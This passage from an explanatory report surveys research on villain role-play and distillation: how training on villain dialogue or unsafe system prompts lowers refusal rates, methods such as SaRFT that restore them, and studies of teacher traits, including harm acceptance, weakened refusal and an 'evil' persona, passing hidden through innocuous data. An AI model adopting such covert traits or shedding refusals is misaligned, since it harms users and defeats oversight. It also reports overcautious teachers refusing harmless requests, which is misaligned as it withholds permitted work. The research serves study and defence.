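| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.89 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.88 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.93 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.81 | 2.69 | 0.46 |

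If safety training were the main cause, the two Claude models should stand out more than they do. Claude Opus 4.1 has the largest fall, but Grok 4 Fast's is only 0.03 smaller, and its maker, xAI, isn't known for cautious models. The other Claude model is in the middle of the table.

The trait scores also fit the safety explanation poorly. Loyal villains lost 3.74 points on average, more than manipulative ones (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33), though no company trains its models against loyalty. There were only 23 loyal villains, but the 110 loyal paragons lost 3.43, about the same as malicious villains. The models had trouble with schemers, while Francis Begbie, the violent thug in *Trainspotting*, was one of the easiest villains in the test, with an average deduction of 1.29. Trouble with Begbie would have been good evidence for the safety explanation.

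An alternative explanation is that characters with something to hide are hard to write. A liar has to keep track of the truth, the lie and what the other person already knows. A loyal character's words may depend on someone who isn't in the room. In the scene at the tower, the largest deduction was for Maeve volunteering the location of a key, and another was for Erawan talking about his brother. CoSER's judge similarly criticized Claude's Elizabeth Bennet for telling her father too much. Assistants learn to volunteer useful information, so helpfulness training could produce indiscreet villains even without safety training.

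The scores may also be unreliable because the judge is itself a language model trained as an assistant, and the study reports no human ratings to check them against. If the judge is poor at recognizing deceit, it might mark a clever lie as a lapse in character. A better experiment would score the same model before and after safety training, with everything else held fixed, and have people rate the villains.

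All the leading models in the study now have successors. Commercial models got much better at CoSER's general test between GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Opus, so they probably play villains better too. But CoSER's scores don't separate characters by morality, so we can't tell from them whether models now play villains as well as heroes. The user who complained that a Gemini 3 model softened any grit in a character was describing a newer model than the one Yi and colleagues tested.

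For a developer who wants training data, the fault matters more than its cause. Suppose Claude Opus 4.1 writes ten thousand villain scenes. Few of them may contain a refusal, so a refusal filter like Magnum's would pass nearly all of them, and the student model would learn to write villains who shout and reveal information under pressure. Choosing GLM-4.6 as the teacher would help, and so would generating several versions of each scene and keeping the slyest. Prompting the model to be nastier might make things worse, since these models already substitute nastiness for cunning.

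### Mixing villains into the training data

Training on villains can also change how a student model behaves outside the story. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role-playing game in which the Joker either explains in detail how to make a bomb or talks about his philosophy and motives. Both replies advance the plot, but the bomb instructions would work for anyone who copied them.

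The researchers began by comparing nine existing models on safety and role-play, and report a trade-off in all of them. Their measure is no help here. They turned each model's average safety score S and role-play score U into shares:

$$P_S=\frac{e^{S}}{e^{S}+e^{U}}, \qquad P_U=\frac{e^{U}}{e^{S}+e^{U}}$$

The two shares always add up to 1, so one falls whenever the other rises. A model that improved at both would still appear to have improved at one and worsened at the other.

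Their controlled experiment is much better. They classed 21 of the 95 English-speaking roles in RoleBench as villains, based on how likely each was to produce biased or harmful text. The villains include Hannibal Lecter, Freddy Krueger, the computer HAL 9000 and, more surprisingly, Jackie Moon, the basketball player in the comedy *Semi-Pro*. They then built six training sets of 25,458 examples each, with the villains' share of the dialogue rising from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on each. The average length of requests and replies was almost the same in all six sets, so the villains' share was the main difference.

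As that share rose, the students got steadily better at role-play, including knowing their characters, matching their speaking style and showing the hostile behaviour expected of villains in a group. Their scores on offensiveness and unfair bias got steadily worse. The researchers plotted these results on a normalised scale, so the size of the changes is unclear.

The safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, such as whether a remark is insulting. A lower score shows that the student chose the wrong option more often, but not that it would insult a user or explain how to build a bomb.

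The content of the dialogue affected safety more than which model wrote it. Most of RoleBench's text came from safety-trained OpenAI models, so if a student model simply inherited its teacher's caution, more of this text should have made it safer, whichever characters were speaking. The refusals had also been deleted from RoleBench, which removed the most obvious trace of OpenAI's safety training.

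Most of what these villains say isn't dangerous. In RoleBench, for example, Hannibal Lecter counts fruit. The student models may have picked up a general manner of contempt and amusement, which then affected their answers to questions about what is offensive.

### One model for each character

*Beware of Your Po!* measured safety more directly by fine-tuning LLaMA-3 8B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training, separately on each of the 95 roles. It then gave the models 520 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench test and used GPT-4o to count the refusals. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests. The role-play models refused 74.8% on average, while their role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

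The average hides large differences between characters:

| Character the model trained on | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Gaston, from *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger | 23.5% |

All four models started from the same weights and trained on text from the same dataset, with the same OpenAI teachers. The 70-point gap between the queen and Krueger must therefore come mainly from the characters. The title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. One model used his playful tone while justifying something harmful, so a character doesn't have to be evil to lead to harmful replies. Even the model trained as Hawking refused less often than the original model.

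Training on role-play text written by commercial models, with the refusals filtered out, made the student far more compliant. Readers of Gosling and Dale might have expected this data to limit the student instead. KuaiRP refused more after training on Claude's dialogue, but its makers had deliberately kept Claude's refusals in the data.

Unsafe guidelines in the system prompt can also cause such a change without any training. When the researchers added them to the original model's prompt, its refusal rate on a different test dropped from 91.4% to 63.3%.

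The tests measure whether a model complies with real requests for harmful help. None of them puts the request inside a scene, so they can't show how many of Krueger's lost refusals would have interrupted a legitimate horror story. They do show why a company would hesitate to train a general-purpose model on a lot of villain dialogue, since the same model also has to answer people who aren't role-playing.

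### Two ways to keep the refusals

Both research groups looked for a way to train on villains without this loss. The method in *Beware of Your Po!* is called SaRFT, for safety-aware role-play fine-tuning, and begins by finding the risky examples in the data. The researchers run the original model under two different system prompts, one with the character's profile and one that also contains unsafe guidelines. An existing reply y to a request x counts as risky if

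$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} > \log\frac{\pi_{\text{role}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where each π is the probability of the reply under the unsafe prompt, the role prompt or no system prompt. The probability with no system prompt is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. If a reply has a probability of one in a million under the role prompt and three in a million under the unsafe one, it is risky.

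The test is relative, and it catches a lot. It marked 41% of Gaston's replies as risky, but also 20% of Hawking's.

The student then trains on all the replies as usual, with a penalty whenever its probabilities on the risky replies move away from the original model's. The results below are averages over ten characters, and refusals are also averaged over three tests. The role-play score measures word overlap with reference answers.

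| Starting model | Refusals before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SaRFT | Role-play, ordinary | Role-play, SaRFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 28.6 | 28.7 |

SaRFT recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals with almost no loss in role-play, by this measure. Choosing the right replies accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers applied the same penalty to replies chosen at random, LLaMA refused 82.9% of requests, more than two thirds of the way from 73.0% to 87.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the student close to the original model on some of its data, regardless of which data is used.

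Another method, ROSE, leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and steers the model towards safer words as it writes. It kept refusals at 94.5% but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play.

Role-players have reason to be a little suspicious of SaRFT's overlap scores. The researchers found that their method had marked Gaston's more abrasive and exaggerated replies as risky, and those are his best lines. The penalty pulls the student back towards how an assistant would have answered there, and word overlap averaged across ten characters could easily miss the loss of character.

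Tang and colleagues instead trained the student to estimate the risk before each reply. One scoring model rates every training example for safety and another rates it for role-play, and the researchers insert both ratings before the character's words. The student learns to write the ratings and then a reply that matches them. It can then aim for strong role-play when a user asks the Joker something harmless, and for safety when the question touches on his crimes.

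Dangerous combinations of villain and question are rare in RoleBench, so the researchers made more. GPT-4 wrote a set of provocative lines for each villain, and a program measured how closely each question in the data resembled them. Call that resemblance G, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then drew a weight for safety from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ:

$$\mu = w_{\min} + (w_{\max}-w_{\min})\cdot \mathrm{sig}\bigl(k(G-0.5)\bigr), \qquad \sigma = 1-G$$

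Here sig is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and k sets its steepness. At G = 0.5 the mean is halfway between the lowest and highest weights. As G approaches 1, the mean moves towards the highest weight and the spread shrinks, so a question close to the villain's crimes almost always gets a high weight for safety. The student wrote 20 replies to each of 4,886 such questions, and the researchers added the safest to its training data.

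Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised LLaMA-3 8B's average safety score from 0.550 to 0.649 and its role-play score from 0.593 to 0.633. The larger Mistral Nemo 12B also improved on safety, from 0.645 to 0.722, but its role-play score fell from 0.673 to 0.644. For that model, the first stage alone, without the extra villain examples, improved both scores. So a developer can sometimes improve both safety and role-play, but pushing further on safety eventually makes role-play worse.

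Three graduate students also held four-turn conversations with five villains and compared the results without knowing which model had written them. They rated the method best for safety and about equal to the others for role-play.

The printed conversations show more clearly how the new model weakens the character. Asked whether he feels remorse, the new model's Joker says he wouldn't call it that, then adds, "I never target innocent lives for fun". Later he promises not to hurt children. The ordinary fine-tuned Joker, asked where he draws the line, replies, "Lines? What are those?" Tang and colleagues present the new answers as safe and still in character, but most people who know the Joker would find them out of character. A score that doesn't distinguish between these two versions is a poor measure of villain role-play.

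### The providers' reasons

OpenAI's case starts from what the user wants. On October 29, 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Under this scheme, a company can build a horror game on an OpenAI model and a player can ask for a frightening murderer. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that AI should help people create "without arbitrary restrictions".

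Two of the Spec's other values address harm. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The Joker's bomb is an easy case. The instructions work just as well when a fictional character gives them, so the fiction does not reduce the foreseeable harm.

With children and people in distress, the danger comes as much from the relationship with the character as from the information it gives. A model playing a villain often can't tell whether the user is a novelist or a lonely teenager. *Beware of Your Po!* cites a *New York Times* report about a 14-year-old boy who became obsessed with an AI character before his suicide, but notes that no definitive evidence links the AI to his death. A villain who tells a despairing hero that nobody would miss him may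 make good drama. If the user is writing about himself, the harm is foreseeable, and a model that cares about the user's circumstances in OpenAI's sense should stop playing the part.

OpenAI (2025) also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational damage among the goals of the previous October's Spec, along with preventing serious harm to users or others. Screenshots of a cruel character spread easily without the story around them, which could damage the company's reputation.

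The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec probably doesn't change much for villains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles. The change most likely to help role-players is in style. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance and, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), wants style to depend more on users' preferences. But KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the villain dialogue a developer collects may be more timid than the rules require.

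Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Two companies are far too few to test whether a model trained to have a good character has more trouble putting it aside to play a villain than a model trained to follow rules. In Moral RolePlay, Claude's villains scored 2.48 to 2.56, below the 2.65 and 2.70 of OpenAI's models, but Grok and Qwen did as badly as Claude.

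### The role-players' reply

Yi and colleagues open their paper with a line from Alfred Hitchcock: "The more successful the villain, the more successful the picture." Role-players make a similar point when they object to filters, arguing that not every story is cheerful. A scene about cruelty needs a cruel character, and a reader who chose the scene and is writing half of it has already agreed to that.

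Yi and colleagues' best evidence is the kind of mistake the models make. Maeve gave away the location of a magical key and lost her temper when she should have been charming, and neither mistake makes anyone safer. If safety training does cause these mistakes, it has removed something harmless with no benefit to the companies. Yi and colleagues ask for training that distinguishes harmful content from fictional antagonism, and argue that models which can't portray bad people will also be less useful in education, art and the social sciences.

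The two sides mostly agree about dangerous information. Tang and colleagues' second Joker, who talks about his philosophy, is a better character than the one with the bomb recipe, and few role-players would miss the recipe. SaRFT's results suggest that a student model can learn a villain's voice and still refuse most real requests for help with a crime. Neither remedy was tested for whether the villain stays wicked in a scene where nobody asks for anything dangerous, and role-players could fairly ask developers to check that too.

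The reply is weaker on vulnerable users. Consent is enough when the user is an adult who understands the scene, but a model can't tell from consent who is typing. A villain's contempt can hurt a person in distress even if the dialogue contains no instructions, and better writing may make it hurt more. A service that verifies ages and watches for signs of crisis could allow its villains much more freedom. An open model running on someone's own computer lacks these safeguards, so any restraint must come from its training or its user.

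## Teacher traits that pass through ordinary training data

The makers of Magnum trained on a Claude dataset labelled "no-refusal", presumably to get Claude's prose without its caution. Even with the refusals deleted, a model trained on the remaining text may learn some of that caution if whatever makes Claude refuse also slightly affects the rest of its writing.

Role-play data is poorly suited to testing whether a teacher's traits pass to its students. The students trained on RoleBench's villains refused far less than before, but the content of the villains' lines could explain the drop. To isolate the teacher's influence, researchers need training text unrelated to the trait they are looking for.

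### Owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher model through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises it. The researchers told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls, for example, and had it write only numbers. Students trained on such numbers named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

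The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. This is probably because a preference slightly shifts many of a model's probabilities, in a pattern that depends on its weights. A student with the same weights can reproduce the pattern most easily by acquiring the preference, but the same numbers may have no effect on a student with different weights. This would be reassuring for role-play developers, who usually pair a commercial teacher with a student from another company.

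A teacher's trait can also pass through ordinary sentences. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as software updates. A model judge removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on the remaining paraphrases, chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and there was no reliable effect for owls.

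Open models give equally uneven results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Mistral's Ministral-8B hardly changed.

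The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a few added weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so it is unclear whether LoRA could explain the GPT-4.1 results. KuaiRP's developers tried LoRA first, then switched to training all the weights, which reduced their exposure to the effect if the paper is right.

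### One teacher in two versions

*Imprinting*, a paper from October 2026, comes closer to how developers use distillation. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to avoid harm and one to accept it, using 22 unfinished statements that Claude wrote with two endings each. One statement begins, "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned the ending about holding the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned the ending that two percent was low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers also pushed each version's internal activity towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn its own ending firmly enough to overcome the push.

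Both versions and the unaltered Qwen3 then answered the same science questions. The researchers kept about 6,900 questions that all three models had answered correctly, and trained a separate student on each model's answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. A teacher also has much less opportunity to show its values when explaining a chemistry problem than when writing a scene at a toll bridge.

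The researchers tested the students on ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its goal and people's safety. In one case, faster routes would halve a delivery fleet's journey times, with a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such cases in which the model takes the safer option.

| Model | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
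| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| The teacher itself | – | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the largest gap, avoiding harm 31% of the time after training on one teacher's science answers and 59% after training on the other's. But it is an older model from the same company as its teacher, so Ministral and IBM's Granite, with gaps of 15 and 23 points, are better evidence that a trait can cross between model families.

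Training on the unaltered teacher's answers raised students' harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points. Most of the harm-accepting teacher's effect was to prevent that rise, and none of its students became significantly less careful than before training.

The harm-avoiding teacher's students became more cautious in general. When the only risk was to low-value property, Qwen2.5-7B pursued its goal 93.5% of the time before training and 85.4% afterwards. A game character with the same habit would hold back even when nobody could get hurt.

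### The 2% of tokens where the teachers differ

The researchers next looked for the part of the text responsible. Write A for the version of the teacher that wrote an answer and B for the other version. A token in the answer is a divergence token if

$$\arg\max_v\, p_A(v \mid x,\, y_{<t}) \;=\; y_t \;\neq\; \arg\max_v\, p_B(v \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where x is the question and the y's are the tokens of the answer. In words, A's most probable next token is the one on the page, and B's is something else. Suppose an answer has reached "the heat will". If A would continue with "spread" and B with "move", then "spread" is a divergence token.

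About 2% of positions met this definition, and none looks suspicious. The harm-accepting version diverged unusually often on "spread", "how" and "rather", and the harm-avoiding one on "hold", "outcome" and "held". "How" was a divergence token 35% of the time it appeared in the harm-accepting version's answers, and never in the other version's. The forty most frequent divergence tokens for each version include no words about harm or safety.

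The researchers then trained new students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss, just as developers usually leave out the request. As a control, they trained other students with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Gap in harm avoidance, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
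| Random tokens | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed more than half of Granite's gap and less than a third of Qwen's. Qwen's drop, to 19.6 points, could also be due to chance. The researchers repeated the original training twice, with nothing left out, using different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights. Qwen's gap was 18.7 points in one repeat and 23.2 in the other. Granite's gap was at least 16.7 in both repeats, so its drop to 9.5 is more convincing.

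Role-play developers couldn't easily copy this method, because finding divergence tokens requires access to the probabilities of two versions of the same teacher. A developer who has bought a dataset of Claude's replies doesn't have a reckless version of Claude to compare them with.

### Rewriting, retraining and mixing

If the trait depends on small choices of wording, having another model paraphrase the teachers' answers might destroy it. The researchers had each of the three student models do this before its training, using nearly the same instruction as Gisler and colleagues. They then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained the more careful one, although the gap ranged from under 4 points to over 26.

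The model that reworded the answers also influenced the result. Qwen2.5-7B became 10 points less careful after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers as reworded by Ministral, but 11 points more careful after training on the same answers as reworded by Granite. A developer who uses one model to rewrite another's text may therefore end up with traits from both.

Later safety training helped but didn't close the gap between students of the harm-accepting and unaltered teachers. The researchers applied direct preference optimization to both groups, using 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% with the harm-accepting teacher and from 45.6% to 52.1% with the unaltered one, so the gap narrowed only from 14.6 points to 12.8. Granite's gap shrank from about 17 points to 7. Fine-tuning on the safer answers alone reduced harm avoidance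 to below 8% in all four students.

Mixing answers from two teachers worked better. When the researchers replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose to 47.4%, about the same as with the unaltered teacher alone. Granite needed three quarters of the answers replaced to recover similarly. The mixture of sources in Pygmalion 2's training data may have diluted each source's hidden influence in the same way.

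A student model can pick up the trait without training on any of the teacher's text. In one experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them token by token, much as in the repair of KuaiRP's tool use. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one, and Granite ended at 33.4% and 42.5%.

### Weaker results with a Mistral teacher

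The researchers repeated the main experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. Its two versions differed in harm avoidance by 27 points, almost as much as Qwen3's 31. But their students differed by only about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Ministral comes from the same company as this teacher, so a shared developer evidently isn't enough to produce a strong effect. The researchers didn't identify the cause.

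Refusals showed even less of a pattern. The students responded to two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and neither teacher's versions produced a consistent order. But this is weak evidence that refusals can't transfer, because the versions of each teacher barely differed in how often they refused. On SORRY-Bench, the harm-accepting Qwen3 complied with 30.7% of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 31.4%.

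The two unaltered teachers differ in both respects, which allows a comparison that *Imprinting* doesn't make. Compliance here means the share of SORRY-Bench requests a model fulfils.

| Model | Harm avoidance, Qwen3 as teacher | Harm avoidance, Mistral as teacher | Compliance, Qwen3 as teacher | Compliance, Mistral as teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The unaltered teacher | 50.6% | 36.8% | 29.1% | 54.3% |
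| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 26.6% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 25.1% | 11.3% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 44.7% | 31.0% | 24.6% | 25.0% |

Students of the more careful teacher were more careful in every case, by 14 to 19 points. Nobody had altered these teachers, so a model's ordinary tendencies may also pass to its students, including when a developer uses Claude or GPT as the teacher. Compliance doesn't follow the teacher in the same way. Granite's compliance ended at about 25% with either teacher, and Qwen2.5-7B complied more after learning from the stricter one. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two sets of answers also differed in style and probably in which questions passed the filter.

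### Tests that measured refusal directly

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, gave the teacher a real difference in refusals to pass on. In chat models, a single direction in the internal activity largely controls refusal. The researchers weakened it to varying degrees in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then had each altered model answer harmless prompts. They trained fresh copies of the same model on those answers and tested them on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each reply was unsafe. Their transfer ratio is

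$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{normal}}}{T_{\text{altered}} - T_{\text{normal}}}$$

where T is the teacher's rate of unsafe replies and S is its student's. A ratio of 0 means that the student picked up none of the change, and 1 means that it picked up all of it. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student's rate was 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher, so the ratio is 54/88, or about 0.61.

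The Llama student's unsafe replies stayed rare for longer as its teacher's became more common. The student gave unsafe replies to only 5% of the requests when its teacher did so for 45%, and to 25% when its teacher did so for 94%.

This is the best evidence so far that a teacher can pass a change in refusals to a student through data that contains no refusals. Its relevance to role-play is limited, though, because teacher and student were always the same model, and because the students learned to refuse less, while role-players worry about students that refuse more.

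The other studies mostly suggest that a model's attitudes can shift separately from its refusals. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher to be evil and had it write only numbers. On 300 open questions, a control student gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% for a student trained on 40,000 of the evil teacher's examples. When one of the questions asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the second student proposed surveillance and suppressing dissent. Yet its chance of opening a reply to a harmful request with a refusal such as "Sorry" hardly changed.

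Van der Weijden and colleagues did see refusals fall when the teacher had a favourite politician. Qwen2.5-7B declined to name a favourite about 20–25% of the time, both before training and after training on numbers generated by an ordinary teacher. The drop may only mean that the student now had an answer to give.

Using a different base model for the student doesn't reliably stop traits from passing either. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, removed every mention of the name from its output and trained a Gemma model on the result. With 100,000 examples, the Gemma student rated Claude as its most likely identity. The amount of data also mattered in their other tests, where students of a teacher that favoured tigers might favour lions at first and tigers only with more examples. A developer who checks a small trial dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears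 only with the full one.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite problem, a teacher that refuses too much, with somewhat reassuring results. It strengthened the refusal direction in four models until they refused about 95–100% of 805 harmless requests, including one for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Students of these teachers refused only 1–4% of the same requests, compared with 1–2% before training. The students did learn some useful caution. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%.

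Li and colleagues' training method kept the students from picking up their teachers' excesses. Each student started from the same model as its teacher and generated its own replies to 100 harmful requests and no harmless ones. The training compared teacher and student only on 50 tokens linked to refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". A role-play student trained to copy every word of a cautious teacher's scenes does not have these protections.

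*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that the teacher's triggered refusals passed more readily to students that matched its probabilities than to students that copied its text.

### How a hidden trait might show in a character

None of these studies tested role-play, so any effect on characters is a guess. Most plausibly, filtering out refusals removes most of the trained model's refusals but leaves it with some of the teacher's leanings about what to do when someone might get hurt. In a story, those leanings would affect what the characters decide. A model playing Maren might never break character and speak as roughly as her profile specifies, yet still let every fugitive through. This would narrow the range of characters the model can play, and counting refusals would not detect the problem.

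The visible content of role-play data probably matters more than anything hidden in it, judging by how widely refusal rates varied with the RoleBench character a model had trained on. A cautious teacher's leanings can also be visible in a scene, since its villains will often relent, and a developer can notice and delete those passages. There is most reason to worry about hidden traits in the general instruction data that PygmalionAI, Anthracite and CoSER's researchers all mixed in, because nobody checks answers about subjects like chemistry for signs of the teacher's caution.

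Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. For role-play, the test could be as simple as having a prospective teacher model play a dozen villains before it writes training data on any subject.

Researchers could also test the effect on characters fairly cheaply by reusing the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of Qwen3. They could have both versions write the same harmless scenes, such as weddings and market days, and train a student model from another company on each set. People who didn't know which student model they were talking to could then play the fugitive and record how often Maren lets them cross for free.
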